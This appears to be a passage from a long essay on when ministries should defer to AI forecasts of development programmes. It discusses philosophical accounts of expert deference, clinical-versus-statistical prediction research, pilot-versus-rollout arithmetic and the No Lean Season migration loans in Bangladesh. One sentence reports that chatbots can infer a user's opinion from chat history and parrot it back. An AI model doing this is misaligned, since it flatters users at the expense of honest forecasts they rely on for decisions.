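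Effects of the same size in SD units can differ in value. In one exercise, Vivalt selects the largest 10% of forecast effects, and notes that this treats every outcome as equally valuable per SD and ignores differences in cost. A ministry that ranked its options this way would prefer a gain of 0.20 SD on a nutrition quiz to a gain of 0.10 SD in children's height.

Something like the optimizer's curse occurs again here, even without forecasting errors. Suppose 20 school programmes raise test scores partly through real learning and partly through practice at exams. The two parts are independent, and each has a mean of 0.05 SD and a standard deviation of 0.05 SD across programmes. A perfect forecaster of test scores picks the programme with the largest total gain, which averages 0.23 SD. On average, half of that gain, about 0.12 SD, is learning. A ministry that could rank the programmes by learning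 alone would gain an average of 0.14 SD of learning.

Getting better at forecasting test scores does not solve this problem. A capable system could help by forecasting outcomes that trials rarely measure, such as what pupils will still know five years later, although these forecasts would be harder to score. It could also predict what families would say they wanted, but the ministry would still have to ask them, because the prediction could be wrong too, and families may want a say in the decision as well as a good result.

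## Whether to replace one's own judgement with the forecaster's

Suppose the ministry has asked families what they want, and the system has a better record on policies like this one than anyone at the ministry. One official, who has worked in the rural districts for years, still expects the counselling programme to fail. According to premise 4, one should act on the more accurate judgement, so the ministry should overrule the official, and perhaps the official should change their mind too.

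### What deference requires

Philosophers usually state deference as a rule about probabilities. If *H* is a claim and P is your own probability, you defer to an expert about *H* when

P(*H* | the expert's probability for *H* is *x*) = *x*

Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, gives the example of someone who is astonished to see a weather app forecast a 30% chance of a hurricane hitting London on Thursday. Deferring to the app means adopting its 30% as your own probability. Roussos links this rule to calibration, since copying a well-calibrated app gives you the right odds. Real experts are imperfectly calibrated, but Roussos thinks people who don't know which way an expert errs should still expect to do better by copying the expert than by keeping their old opinion.

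The rule of adopting an expert's probability fails if you know something the expert doesn't. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, imagines a forecaster who gives rain a 5% chance, unaware that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. Instead of 5%, Elga should adopt the probability the forecaster would give if she knew about the seeding, since she still knows far more about weather than he does.

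Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of expert explains why. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall, 2004), a "database expert" deserves deference for having more information, and an "analyst expert" for being better at judging what a given piece of information supports. You can copy a database expert's probability only if the expert knows everything relevant that you know. With an analyst, you supply your own evidence *E* and adopt the result:

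P(*H* | the analyst's probabilities are P′) = P′(*H* | *E*)

The system knows more than the official about the published trials, because it has read them and the official mostly hasn't. But the official knows more about the districts themselves, and there the system is at most better at working out what the evidence implies.

### A local fact the system lacks

The system gives counselling an 80% chance of success. The official once worked in the study setting and remembers the weekly visits by health workers, which do not appear in any published trial report. The ministry's country has no such visits.

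Suppose the system had allowed a 10% chance that success abroad depended on some condition like this, which the target country lacks. If so, it would give the programme a 20% chance, and otherwise about 87%. Its forecast combines the two:

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 87% = 80%

The official knows which case applies, so the official should use 20%. But the official couldn't have worked out that figure without the system, because it comes from dozens of other programmes that the system has read about. Alone, the official might have guessed 40%.

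The system's 80% shouldn't get as much weight as the 40%, because the system arrived at it without knowing about the visits. Averaging the two gives 60%, so if the ministry funds anything with more than an even chance of success, it would fund a programme that will probably fail.

Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, calls evidence "admissible" if you should still defer to the expert after learning it. Most of what an official reads in the newspaper is admissible because the system has read it too, but the memory of the weekly visits is not admissible until someone tells the system about them.

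So the first remedy is to tell the system. This is quick and cheap. The forecast that Astral Codex Ten describes buying from FutureSearch, for example, took five minutes and cost $8. If the new forecast is close to 20%, the disagreement is over. If it barely moves, the official should ask why. The system's evidence may include similar programmes that worked without home visits, which the official may not have known about.

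This remedy can go wrong if the official also reveals a preference. Alexander complains that chatbots, at their worst, work out a user's opinion from the chat history and parrot it back. To avoid this, a colleague could submit the fact without saying which programme anyone favours. The official could also report selectively, mentioning the missing health workers but leaving out the new clinics. It would be safer to ask the system first which local conditions would change its forecast most, and then report on all of them. That would also help an honest official who had not thought to mention the visits.

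### Advisers who are unsure of themselves

A good forecaster may assign less than full probability to its own reliability, which causes a problem for the simple rule of copying all its probabilities. Suppose you take it as given that a system's probabilities are the ones to follow, but the system assigns that claim a probability of only 70%. Under the rule, you would have to assign 70% to a claim you have taken as given.

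In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) consider the popular repair of adopting the opinions the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. They show that someone can follow this rule and still defer to an adviser known to favour the wrong answer every time. They propose instead that you defer to an expert if you would rather have any decision made with the expert's probabilities than with your own, which they compare to giving someone power of attorney. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert to be more accurate than you on every reasonable measure.

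A better Brier score is therefore not enough. Suppose half of all proposed programmes work, and the official gives each one a 50% chance. The system gives half of them 90% and the rest 10%, but it is overconfident: 75% of the programmes in the first group work, and 25% of those in the second. Its Brier score is

0.75 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.81 = 0.21

in either group, which is better than the official's 0.25. Now suppose each programme costs $80 million and brings benefits worth $100 million if it works. Funding one makes sense only if its chance of success is above 80%. A ministry that used the system's probabilities would fund every programme in the first group and lose $5 million on each, on average (0.75 × 100 − 80). The official would have funded none and lost nothing. If the programmes cost $60 million, the ministry would gain an average of $15 million on each one it funded, and the official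 would again have funded none.

So premise 4 is false if "more accurate" means only a better average score. The ministry can make it true here by correcting the forecasts, reading the system's 90% as 75%, provided it knows how overconfident the system is about programmes like these. Underconfidence does less harm. Suppose a system gave 70% to programmes that work 85% of the time, and 30% to those that work 15% of the time. A ministry that used these forecasts would miss some good investments, but it would never do worse on average than if it used the official's 50%.

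Dorst and colleagues also allow for deferring on only some questions, since people trust a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. A ministry could likewise let the system choose between two textbooks that many countries have tested, but choose a nutrition programme itself.

### Whether an authority's judgement replaces one's reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons" and doesn't merely join them (quoted in Jäger 2022, *Epistemic Authority*). On this view, the official should not only copy the forecaster's number but also stop using personal reasons to predict whether counselling will work, though Zagzebski adds that replacing reasons doesn't mean ignoring them.

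Zagzebski relies mainly on the track-record argument, which is right about people who overrule an authority at random. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and an official overrules it on ten. If those ten are typical, the system had eight of them right, so the official makes eight right answers wrong, corrects two, and ends with 74 right. But if the official can pick ten questions of which the system got seven wrong, the total rises to 84. Overruling improves the total when the system is wrong in more than half of the chosen cases, which can happen even if the official is much less accurate than the system overall.

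Critics of Zagzebski, such as Jennifer Lackey, think people should weigh an authority's opinion together with all their other evidence. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. The instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining, and Bocheński followed. Jäger points out that the instructor may not have considered the trainee's reasons, which could have been good.

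Defenders of replacement reply that some claims fall outside the authority's domain. In an example by Constantin and Grundmann, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but an ordinary person looks up on a clear night and can't see it. Constantin and Grundmann say this person may rely on the observation, because anyone can check the claim as well as the astronomer can. Jäger finds the reply odd, since it implies that the astronomer would lose authority over the claim even if the observer did see the comet.

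The dispute hardly matters for local facts. As with the comet, anyone in the districts can see whether health workers visit households, so both sides would let the official use that fact. They disagree about whether an official who has read the same trials as the system, but is more impressed by them, should go above 80%. Zagzebski's view is more attractive here, because the 80% already reflects the trials, and raising it to 90% because they were impressive would count them twice. Jäger doubts that this charge of double counting can be made precise. He also thinks that agreement with an authority can show that your own reasons are good, which seems right but is a weak reason to go beyond the authority's figure.

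Jäger also objects that a good teacher helps pupils see where their reasons go wrong, rather than wanting them to drop those reasons and copy the answer. This matters to a ministry because an official who understood why the system expected counselling to work would notice if a clinic closed or the food stopped arriving, while one who had only copied the 80% might not.

### AI systems as authorities

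Most of this debate concerns human authorities, who have beliefs and can invite people to trust them. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald argues that AI systems are similar enough to human authorities that philosophers should widen the concept to include them. He says that both, for example, know more than the people who rely on them and are hard for those people to follow. Jäger accepts that theories and instruments can have authority, but suggests that they get it from the people who produced them.

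Lange accepts that some AI systems are authorities but would treat an AI's output as one part of the total evidence, partly because people who always defer may lose the expertise they need to notice a mistake. An AI may also show few outward signs of error, whereas Elga could see that a forecaster was drunk.

Some checks need no expertise in the subject. Jäger describes Thomas Grundmann's suggestion that laypeople can look for logical mistakes, disagreement among authorities, and conflicts with what other fields have established. An official could ask the system separately for the chance that stunting will fall by at least 10% and the chance that it will fall by at least 20%. If the second figure is higher, the forecasts contradict each other. Disagreement is harder to use. If one system gives counselling an 80% chance of working and another gives it 40%, the official can't adopt both forecasts,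 and Roussos concludes that no rule of deference can resolve such a conflict.

An absurd forecast is also a reason to stop deferring. Elga would follow a forecaster who expected snow, but not one who expected a rain of eggplants. In Zagzebski's example, you should stop treating your doctor as an authority if they tell you to take 4,000 pills a day. But a forecaster that is better than any person will sometimes make strange-looking forecasts that are right, so surprise alone isn't enough reason to stop deferring.

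### What happens when people overrule predictions

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a justified exception to following a statistical prediction in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). An equation gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. If the family doctor then reports that the professor has just broken a leg, any sensible person would abandon the equation's prediction.

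Psychologists have since called any such fact a broken leg, and found that people see too many of them. In a 1989 review in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported that clinicians allowed to override statistical predictions made more wrong changes than right ones. A fractured leg is an unusually good reason for an exception because it is rare, nobody disputes that it happened, and it nearly determines the outcome, none of which is true of a clinician's impression that a patient seems more motivated than most.

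William Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, compared clinicians with formulas and other fixed rules in 136 studies of health and behaviour. The mechanical method was clearly better in 63 studies and about as good in 65, and the clinicians were clearly better in eight. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate, and they kept their advantage over experienced clinicians.

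Grove and Meehl (1996) suspected that the eight exceptions were due partly to chance and partly to clinicians having information that the formulas lacked. This fits Hall's distinction, since the clinicians were the weaker analysts but did better when they had the larger database. Bishop and Trout (2002) include the same restriction in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, where they conclude that simple statistical rules predict at least as well as experts, and usually better, when both have the same evidence.

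These results apply imperfectly to the ministry's case. A formula for predicting which prisoners will reoffend usually comes from records of similar prisoners in a similar system. The ministry's forecast is for a place where nobody has tried the programme, so "broken legs", meaning decisive facts that the forecast doesn't take into account, may be more common. Grove's studies give the official good reason to distrust a personal reading of the trials, but much less reason to keep quiet about the missing health workers.

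Someone who overrules an algorithm can't always tell whether the exception is a good one. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial and could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen the exceptions at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to use relevant private information more and react less to dramatic recent events. A rule against overruling would have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the best judges.

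Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments with people and AI systems in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The result depended on whether the people or the AI were better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were better at the task also seem to have been better at knowing when to trust the AI.

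So if a ministry's system forecasts better than its staff, adding the staff's judgement case by case may make the forecasts worse. However, many of the experiments used older systems and gave people no information beyond what the AI had, so they didn't test what happens when someone knows about a broken leg.

Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky reached a similar result in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an experiment in which people checked facts with an AI's help. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and left uncertain cases to people. That policy could fail the ministry, because a system that has no information about the weekly visits can be confident and wrong, and it would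 then decide alone.

People can also add information without deciding when to overrule the forecaster. In *AIA Forecaster*, combining AI forecasts with market prices improved on the prices alone, and nobody had to decide which to trust on each question. A ministry could likewise record its officials' probabilities before they see the system's, then combine the two with weights based on past accuracy. This works only for officials who have answered enough questions, and few have made fifty scored forecasts about nutrition programmes.

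### The forecast for an AI treaty

In July 2026 Alexander had to decide whether to accept an unwelcome forecast. Alexander asked two systems for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1%, and a system from its rival Preseen gave 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently put much of its money and effort into such a treaty.

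Alexander didn't accept the figures, because the question seemed to fall outside what AI forecasters are probably good at. They have long records on elections and on whether two countries will go to war within a year, but much less of a record on slow, society-wide or very unusual events. Alexander added that AI experts had beaten superforecasters in the past at predicting the course of AI, but admitted that it looked bad to predict that other people would stubbornly distrust AI forecasters and then reject the first forecast that seriously challenged Alexander's own worldview.

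Others share the worry about range. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a February 2026 survey report by the Forecasting Research Institute. Many respondents thought AI did very well on sports, weather and financial data but struggled with geopolitics, where data are sparse and context matters. An unprecedented treaty raises that kind of question. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but it did not conduct the survey.

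Even so, the objection doesn't give Alexander a reason to put the chance of such a treaty above the systems' 1%. If nobody has tested them on such treaties, that figure could be too high as easily as too low. The objection is a reason to give the forecast less weight and to fall back on other evidence, such as how often rival powers have agreed to limit a valuable technology and let each other inspect it. The record of AI experts is better evidence, since anyone can look it up, but it concerns how fast AI would advance, and knowing that doesn't make someone good at predicting diplomacy.

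The two systems' agreement adds little to the case against Alexander, because forecasting systems often share mistakes. A human superforecaster roughly agreed with both systems on another of Alexander's questions, about halving the number of colds by 2040, but Alexander doesn't report asking a superforecaster about the treaty.

Alexander could have accepted the forecasts and still supported the campaign. The 1% forecast is the chance of a treaty, but donors need to know how much their money changes that chance. Suppose it is 1% with the campaign and 0.5% without it. The campaign is then worth funding if the treaty would be worth more than 200 times the campaign's cost. Someone who thinks the treaty might prevent a catastrophe could easily believe that. People have less reason to dispute an unwelcome forecast when they can accept it and still support the campaign.

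### Telling an exception from an excuse

Other people can check the official's objection, because the official has named a condition, the weekly visits, that was present in the study setting and is absent at home. Even a colleague who loves the counselling programme could confirm both facts with a phone call and a list of staff. They would also know that losing the visits can only make the programme harder to deliver. Nobody can check Alexander's objection, "this is outside its range", or tell how the gap would affect the programme, until someone says what the system is missing.

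This suggests that people should overrule a forecaster only when they can name a condition the forecaster missed and others can check it. The person who wants the exception should write down the condition and how far it should move the forecast, and show that the forecaster didn't account for it. Someone with no stake in the answer should then check that the condition is real.

| Reason for overruling the 80% | Can others check it? | What the ministry should do |
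|---|---|---|
| No health workers visit homes here | Yes, from staff records | Tell the system and use the new forecast |
| "Our country is different" | No | Ask what differs, and otherwise keep the forecast |
| An experienced nurse has a bad feeling about it | Not yet | Ask the nurse what might go wrong, and look into it |
| Nobody has scored the system on programmes like this | Yes, from its record | Trust the forecast less in both directions |

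A condition can be true and checkable but still irrelevant. Anyone who dislikes a programme can find many differences between two countries, and most of them won't matter. So before checking whether a condition holds, the ministry should ask the system what it would forecast with and without it. If the answers are 80% and 78%, the condition doesn't justify an exception. The ministry should also look as hard for conditions that would raise the forecast, because an official who finds reasons to lower the forecast for a programme they dislike might have found reasons to raise it for one they favour.

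The test will reject some good judgements. The nurse with 20 years in the districts may have noticed something important that she can't put into words, as perhaps some of the best judges in the bail study had. A ministry that listened only to reasons it could check would lose that knowledge. It could still ask the nurse for a probability and record how such forecasts turn out, along with every time someone overruled the system. If the system would have been right in more than half of those overrides, the ministry is making too many exceptions.

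People can name some conditions but not yet check them, so these pass only part of the test. The nurse might say that mothers won't take advice from a counsellor from another district. Staff records can't show whether this is true, and mothers who have never met such a counsellor may not know either. The ministry could find out by sending a few such counsellors to a few villages.

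## Testing a recommendation before acting on it

Even if the system is right that a programme has a 60% chance of success, there is a 40% chance of wasting the whole budget, so a minister who trusts the system may still have reason to test its advice first. But sending a few counsellors to a few villages takes time and money. Whether to run the test depends on what it costs, how much the minister can learn from it and what families lose while they wait.

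### Pilot or rollout

Suppose a programme costs 10 per household. If local conditions are right, it brings each household benefits worth 30, and otherwise it brings nothing. There are one million households, and a perfectly calibrated system gives a 60% chance that conditions are right. If the ministry starts everywhere at once, it can expect to gain

1 million × (0.6 × 30 − 10) = 8 million

Alternatively, a pilot costing 0.5 million would show for certain whether conditions are right. While it runs, 10% of households miss their chance, perhaps because their children grow too old. If the pilot succeeds, the ministry gains 20 on each of the other 900,000 households, or 18 million in all. If it fails, the ministry stops. The expected gain is

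0.6 × 18 million − 0.5 million = 10.3 million

At 90% the order reverses, with immediate rollout worth 17 million (0.9 × 30 − 10, in millions) and the pilot 15.7 million (0.9 × 18 − 0.5). The two are equal when the chance is about 79%. Immediate rollout loses money on average if the chance is below 33%, but a pilot is worth running even at 3%.

A ministry choosing what to pilot should therefore consider how well each programme might turn out, as well as its average forecast. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, ranking effects by the upper end of the model's range instead of its average forecast would have replaced 21% to 40% of those in the top tenth.

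The calculation assumes that the ministry cares only about the average gain, that the pilot's results are never misleading, and that the ministry spends the full 10 per household before it notices a failure. The table shows, in millions, what happens when the last two assumptions change.

| | Rollout at 60% | Pilot at 60% | Rollout at 90% | Pilot at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8.0 | 10.3 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
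| Pilot gives the right answer 80% of the time | 8.0 | 7.4 | 17.0 | 14.8 |
| Failed rollout costs another 15 per household | 2.0 | 10.3 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| Ministry can stop after spending a fifth | 11.2 | 10.3 | 17.8 | 15.7 |

A noisy pilot sometimes leads the ministry to drop a good programme or expand a useless one. At 60%, this pilot would have to be right about 84% of the time to be worth running. At 90%, the ministry should go ahead even after a bad result, so running the pilot only wastes money and time. Chou and colleagues advise organisations to ask beforehand what evidence from real users would change their decision, especially if that evidence could be noisy.

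Some pilots fail to show whether a programme works. The charity Evidence Action tested advice to mothers on infant feeding in western Kenya, modelled on a programme in Malawi that had improved children's growth. The results were inconclusive because of contamination, which usually means that comparison families were also exposed to the programme, and the charity dropped the idea.

The third row describes a rollout that the ministry can't easily undo, for example because it has given staff permanent jobs, as the Kenyan government did with its contract teachers. A pilot is then slightly better than rolling out at once, even at 90%. If the ministry can spot failure early and stop, rolling out at once is better even at 60%.

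The example also assumes that conditions are right everywhere or nowhere. If they are right in 60% of districts, a pilot in one district reveals little about the rest, so the ministry has to choose its sites carefully. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) proposes choosing a few test sites to minimize the total difference between each of the other places and the test site most similar to it. It applies the method to 41 migration routes in Bangladesh, which differ in distance, wages and cost of living.

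### No Lean Season

In Rangpur, in northern Bangladesh, farm labourers run short of food every autumn, when there is little work before the harvest and rice is expensive. About a third of poor households send someone to work elsewhere for a few months. Others would like to but can't afford the bus fare.

*Underinvestment in a Profitable Technology* (Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak, 2014) reports a 2008 randomized trial of 1,900 households, some of which were offered $8.50 if a member migrated for the season. The offer raised the share of households that sent a migrant from 36% to 58%, and it worked equally well as a grant or an interest-free loan. According to the researchers' later policy brief, households that took up the offer spent about 30% more and ate about 500 more calories per person per day. One and three years later, with no new money, households that had received the offer were still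 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to send a migrant.

A second trial, in 2013, failed to increase migration, possibly because of political violence that year. A third, in 2014, did better than the first. The offer raised migration by 25 percentage points in villages where 14% of eligible households received it, and by 40 percentage points where 70% did.

Evidence Action turned the idea into a programme called No Lean Season. Transfer looked unusually likely to succeed because the expansion kept the same kind of loan, the same part of the country and a local partner from the earlier trials. In VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017), the people behind the programme cited Deaton and Cartwright on the difficulty of applying results in new settings. They also described checking whether migration weakened the networks through which villagers help one another in bad years. Early findings suggested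 that it strengthened them.

GiveWell named No Lean Season a top charity in November 2017. It had estimated that the programme was about five times as cost-effective as giving cash, according to its *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*. It expected the programme to achieve 80% of the 2014 trial's larger effect, which would be about 32 points.

That autumn the programme offered loans to 158,155 households, up from 16,268 the year before, and expanded from two districts to eight. Researchers randomly chose which branches of the local partner would make offers. Even in the two original districts, migration rose by only 4 percentage points, an increase the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Incomes and food consumption didn't improve either.

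### Why the loans stopped working

The researchers' main explanation is that the loans went to people who would have migrated anyway. According to *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2019), the organisers expected 72,000 eligible households and set a target of 40,000 loans, enough to cover both the third who always migrate and the 22% who would go only with a loan. But the loan officers worked faster than expected and found 150,000 eligible households, while local regulations kept the target at 40,000. About 50,000 of the 150,000 households would have sent a migrant anyway, enough to use up every loan.

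Officers also had a reason to look for such people first. According to The Economist's *More is less*, many officers seem to have been expected to sign up 450 migrants each. A household that already plans to send someone will probably take a loan, while one that has never sent anyone may take up the officer's time and then decline.

In 2018 the organisers dropped the targets and told officers to look for households that would migrate only with help. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023, preliminary draft) reports that migration then rose by 12 percentage points in the original districts, well below the 2014 effect but statistically compatible with the 2008 one. Only about half of eligible households remembered receiving an offer, and those most likely to migrate anyway remembered it most often. The researchers estimate that officers put almost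 twice as much effort into reaching people who would have migrated anyway as into reaching those who needed the loan. This estimate uses households' memory of an offer to measure officers' effort, and the trial wasn't designed to test how officers behaved.

Mitchell and colleagues could test other explanations more directly. If thousands of extra migrants had taken each other's jobs, migration should have fallen in villages next to those with loans, but it rose slightly. To check whether the population had changed, the researchers reweighted the 2008 effects to match the households of 2018, much as Pearl and Bareinboim's formula does. The reweighted data predicted an effect of 21.9 points, barely different from the pilot's. A forecaster who had applied the formula correctly to all the recorded characteristics would have expected nearly twice the actual effect.

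The 2018 programme had no effect in the six new districts. These districts border the original ones, and their eligible households had similar incomes, education and histories of migration. Mistargeting doesn't explain this gap well, since households in the new districts remembered their offers about as often as those in the original districts. Some unrecorded condition may have differed, but nobody has identified it.

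In 2018, 41% of eligible households migrated with a loan, compared with 42% in 2008. Anyone who had looked only at these loan records would have concluded that the programme worked as well as ever, because the records couldn't show which households would have migrated without one.

### Evidence Action's decision to stop

Evidence Action had promised to test its programmes at every stage of growth. Karen Levy of the charity said in a story carried by WJCT (2019), "If we find that they're not having impact, then we'll shut it down." Evidence Action stopped raising money for No Lean Season in November 2018, and GiveWell removed the programme from its list of top charities. GiveWell now expected 40% of the 2014 effect, or about 16 points. That estimate proved fairly close for the original districts but much too high for the new ones.

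Evidence Action meant to wait for the 2018 results, but in February 2019 it learned of allegations that its local partner had been involved in bribery over the programme's official approval. It ended the partnership. An outside investigation couldn't confirm that anyone had paid a bribe. In *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program*, the charity estimated that finding a new partner and rebuilding might take one to two years, and concluded that its money and attention would do more good elsewhere. It stressed that it was not claiming migration subsidies don't work.

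The statement also described an accident in January 2019, when a truck fell onto a shelter where migrants were sleeping and killed 13 people. Five of the dead came from households in the programme, and four of those were boys aged 15 to 17. The accident didn't drive the decision, and there was no sign in the trials that the programme had increased migration by minors. But a forecast of income and calories would have left such risks out.

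*Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season* explains that GiveWell still thought the decision to expand had been reasonable, because the evidence from small trials was good and the charity also tested the larger programme. That seems right, since the small trials had shown that the loans could work and only a full-size trial could show that they had stopped working.

### Questions for the system

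Before acting on a recommendation, a ministry should ask the system four things:

1. Which support factors does the forecast assume?
2. For which of them is there evidence from the target setting?
3. What would the forecast be if each one were missing?
4. What early observation would show that the programme is failing?

For No Lean Season in 2017, the answers to three of these might have looked like this.

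| Assumption | Evidence by 2017 | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Many families want to migrate but can't afford the fare | Trials in two of the eight districts | Few first-time migrants among borrowers in new districts |
| Loan officers reach those families | Only from trials that researchers supervised | More past migrants among borrowers than in the trials |
| Migrants can find work | The 2014 trial, where most eligible households in some villages had offers | Migrants come home early without earnings |
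| No floods or strikes | The failed 2013 trial was a warning | Flood and strike warnings |

The second sign did appear. Bryan and colleagues found that past migrants made up a disproportionate share of borrowers in 2017, unlike in the smaller rounds. The organisers could have worried earlier, when they counted 150,000 eligible households but had only 40,000 loans to give.

Answers to the third question show which facts to check first. In the pilot example, suppose the 60% depends on whether health workers already visit homes, which the system thinks is 75% likely. The programme has an 80% chance of working if they do and no chance if they don't. The ministry can find out with a phone call. If the workers visit, it should roll out the programme at once, for an expected gain of 14 million. Otherwise it should do nothing. The call is therefore worth 0.75 × 14 = 10.5 million, slightly more than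 the pilot, and doesn't delay the rollout.

The ministry should vary the programme's design in the same way. *Encouragement and Distortionary Effects of Conditional Cash Transfers* (Bryan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) tested payments for seasonal migration in rural Indonesia and found that results got worse once the payment exceeded the cost of travel. A system with evidence only from Bangladesh might predict that a larger payment would do more good.

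A system can produce a fluent list of support factors without having used any of them in its forecast. To check, the ministry can ask for forecasts with and without each factor, as it would when checking an official's objection. If the system describes home visits as essential but gives 80% either way, the forecast doesn't depend on them. Chou and colleagues recommend recording an experiment's findings separately from the proposed explanations. It would help the ministry to do the same here, by recording the measured 4-point effect in Bangladesh separately from the plausible explanation about loan officers.

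### How aid agencies have used AI forecasts

Aid agencies already act on AI forecasts, mostly to decide where and when to send help. In Nigeria's Kogi State in 2024, the charity GiveDirectly combined forecasts from Google's Flood Hub with information from residents, who identified flood patterns and watched water levels. According to Ya Libnan's *When AI gives families time to escape a flood* (2026), GiveDirectly paid 3,250 people a first instalment of $105 each before the river peaked on 21 October. Some families used the money to move children and older relatives to safer ground.

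The World Food Programme can't reach all 6 million Somalis who face hunger, so it uses AI analysis of its partners' data to place supplies before conditions get worse (UN News, 2026: *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families*). The British government also plans to use AI forecasts to help other countries prepare for extreme weather (Hunt, 2026: *UK government to use AI to improve global preparation for climate shocks*).

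In these cases the AI forecasts a flood, a storm or a shortage, and people decide how to respond. The residents in Kogi could check a flood forecast by looking at the river, but a ministry that lets a system choose between counselling and cash has no comparable check until the programme has run for a while.

Governments also use machine learning to estimate which households are poor. Pritadrajati (2026) warns in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* that more accurate predictions don't show that aid is better targeted. Some households are missing from the data, and others change their behaviour in response to eligibility rules. A government would have to check who received the money, as the researchers in Bangladesh did.

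### The case against waiting

Delay harms the people who go without help. In the pilot example, 100,000 households miss a programme that will probably help them. Rain in northeastern Uganda stopped in late May 2026, and by October the drought had destroyed about 98% of crops in the Karamoja region. Roberts (2026), in *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not*, writes that forecasters had predicted this months earlier, and that donors had paid only a fifth of what was needed for the wider emergency. A trial was unnecessary to show that hungry people need food, and a pilot would have finished after the harvest had failed.

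Acting early can also waste money. In Turkana, Kenya, an eight-person team from the International Rescue Committee spent six months preparing to pay 1,300 households if official forecasts of drought or flood crossed a threshold. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) reports that the forecasts never crossed it, so no cash went out, but the preparations cost about $112,000, or $86 per household. That may have been a fair price for being ready, just as insurance can be worth buying even if the house never burns down.

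Vivalt points out that decision makers often have no trial to consult, so the alternative to an AI forecast is a human guess. Trials are also expensive, so Vivalt suggests concentrating research where AI forecasts are uncertain and the results could change a policy. By that standard, a ministry shouldn't run a pilot of a programme that has a 95% chance of working and is easy to stop.

Small pilots can also mislead, since they rarely reveal the effects of scale. One remedy is to start with a large part of the country, chosen at random, and measure the difference. Suppose the ministry in the pilot example starts with half the households, pays 0.5 million to measure the effect, and learns for certain whether the programme works at scale. At 60%, this is worth

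0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10.8 − 0.5 = 8.9 million

A small pilot that was always right would be worth more, at 10.3 million. But if the pilot is right only 80% of the time because it can't show what happens at scale, it is worth 7.4 million, and starting with half the country is the best of the three options.

People who demand local proof may also be protecting their own power to decide. An official who has lost the argument about a forecast can always ask for another study. A minister can test for this by asking the official to write down, before the pilot starts, which result would justify going ahead. If no result would, the official is using the pilot to block the policy. But a request for a pilot can be right whatever the motive, as the Bangladeshi government's was.
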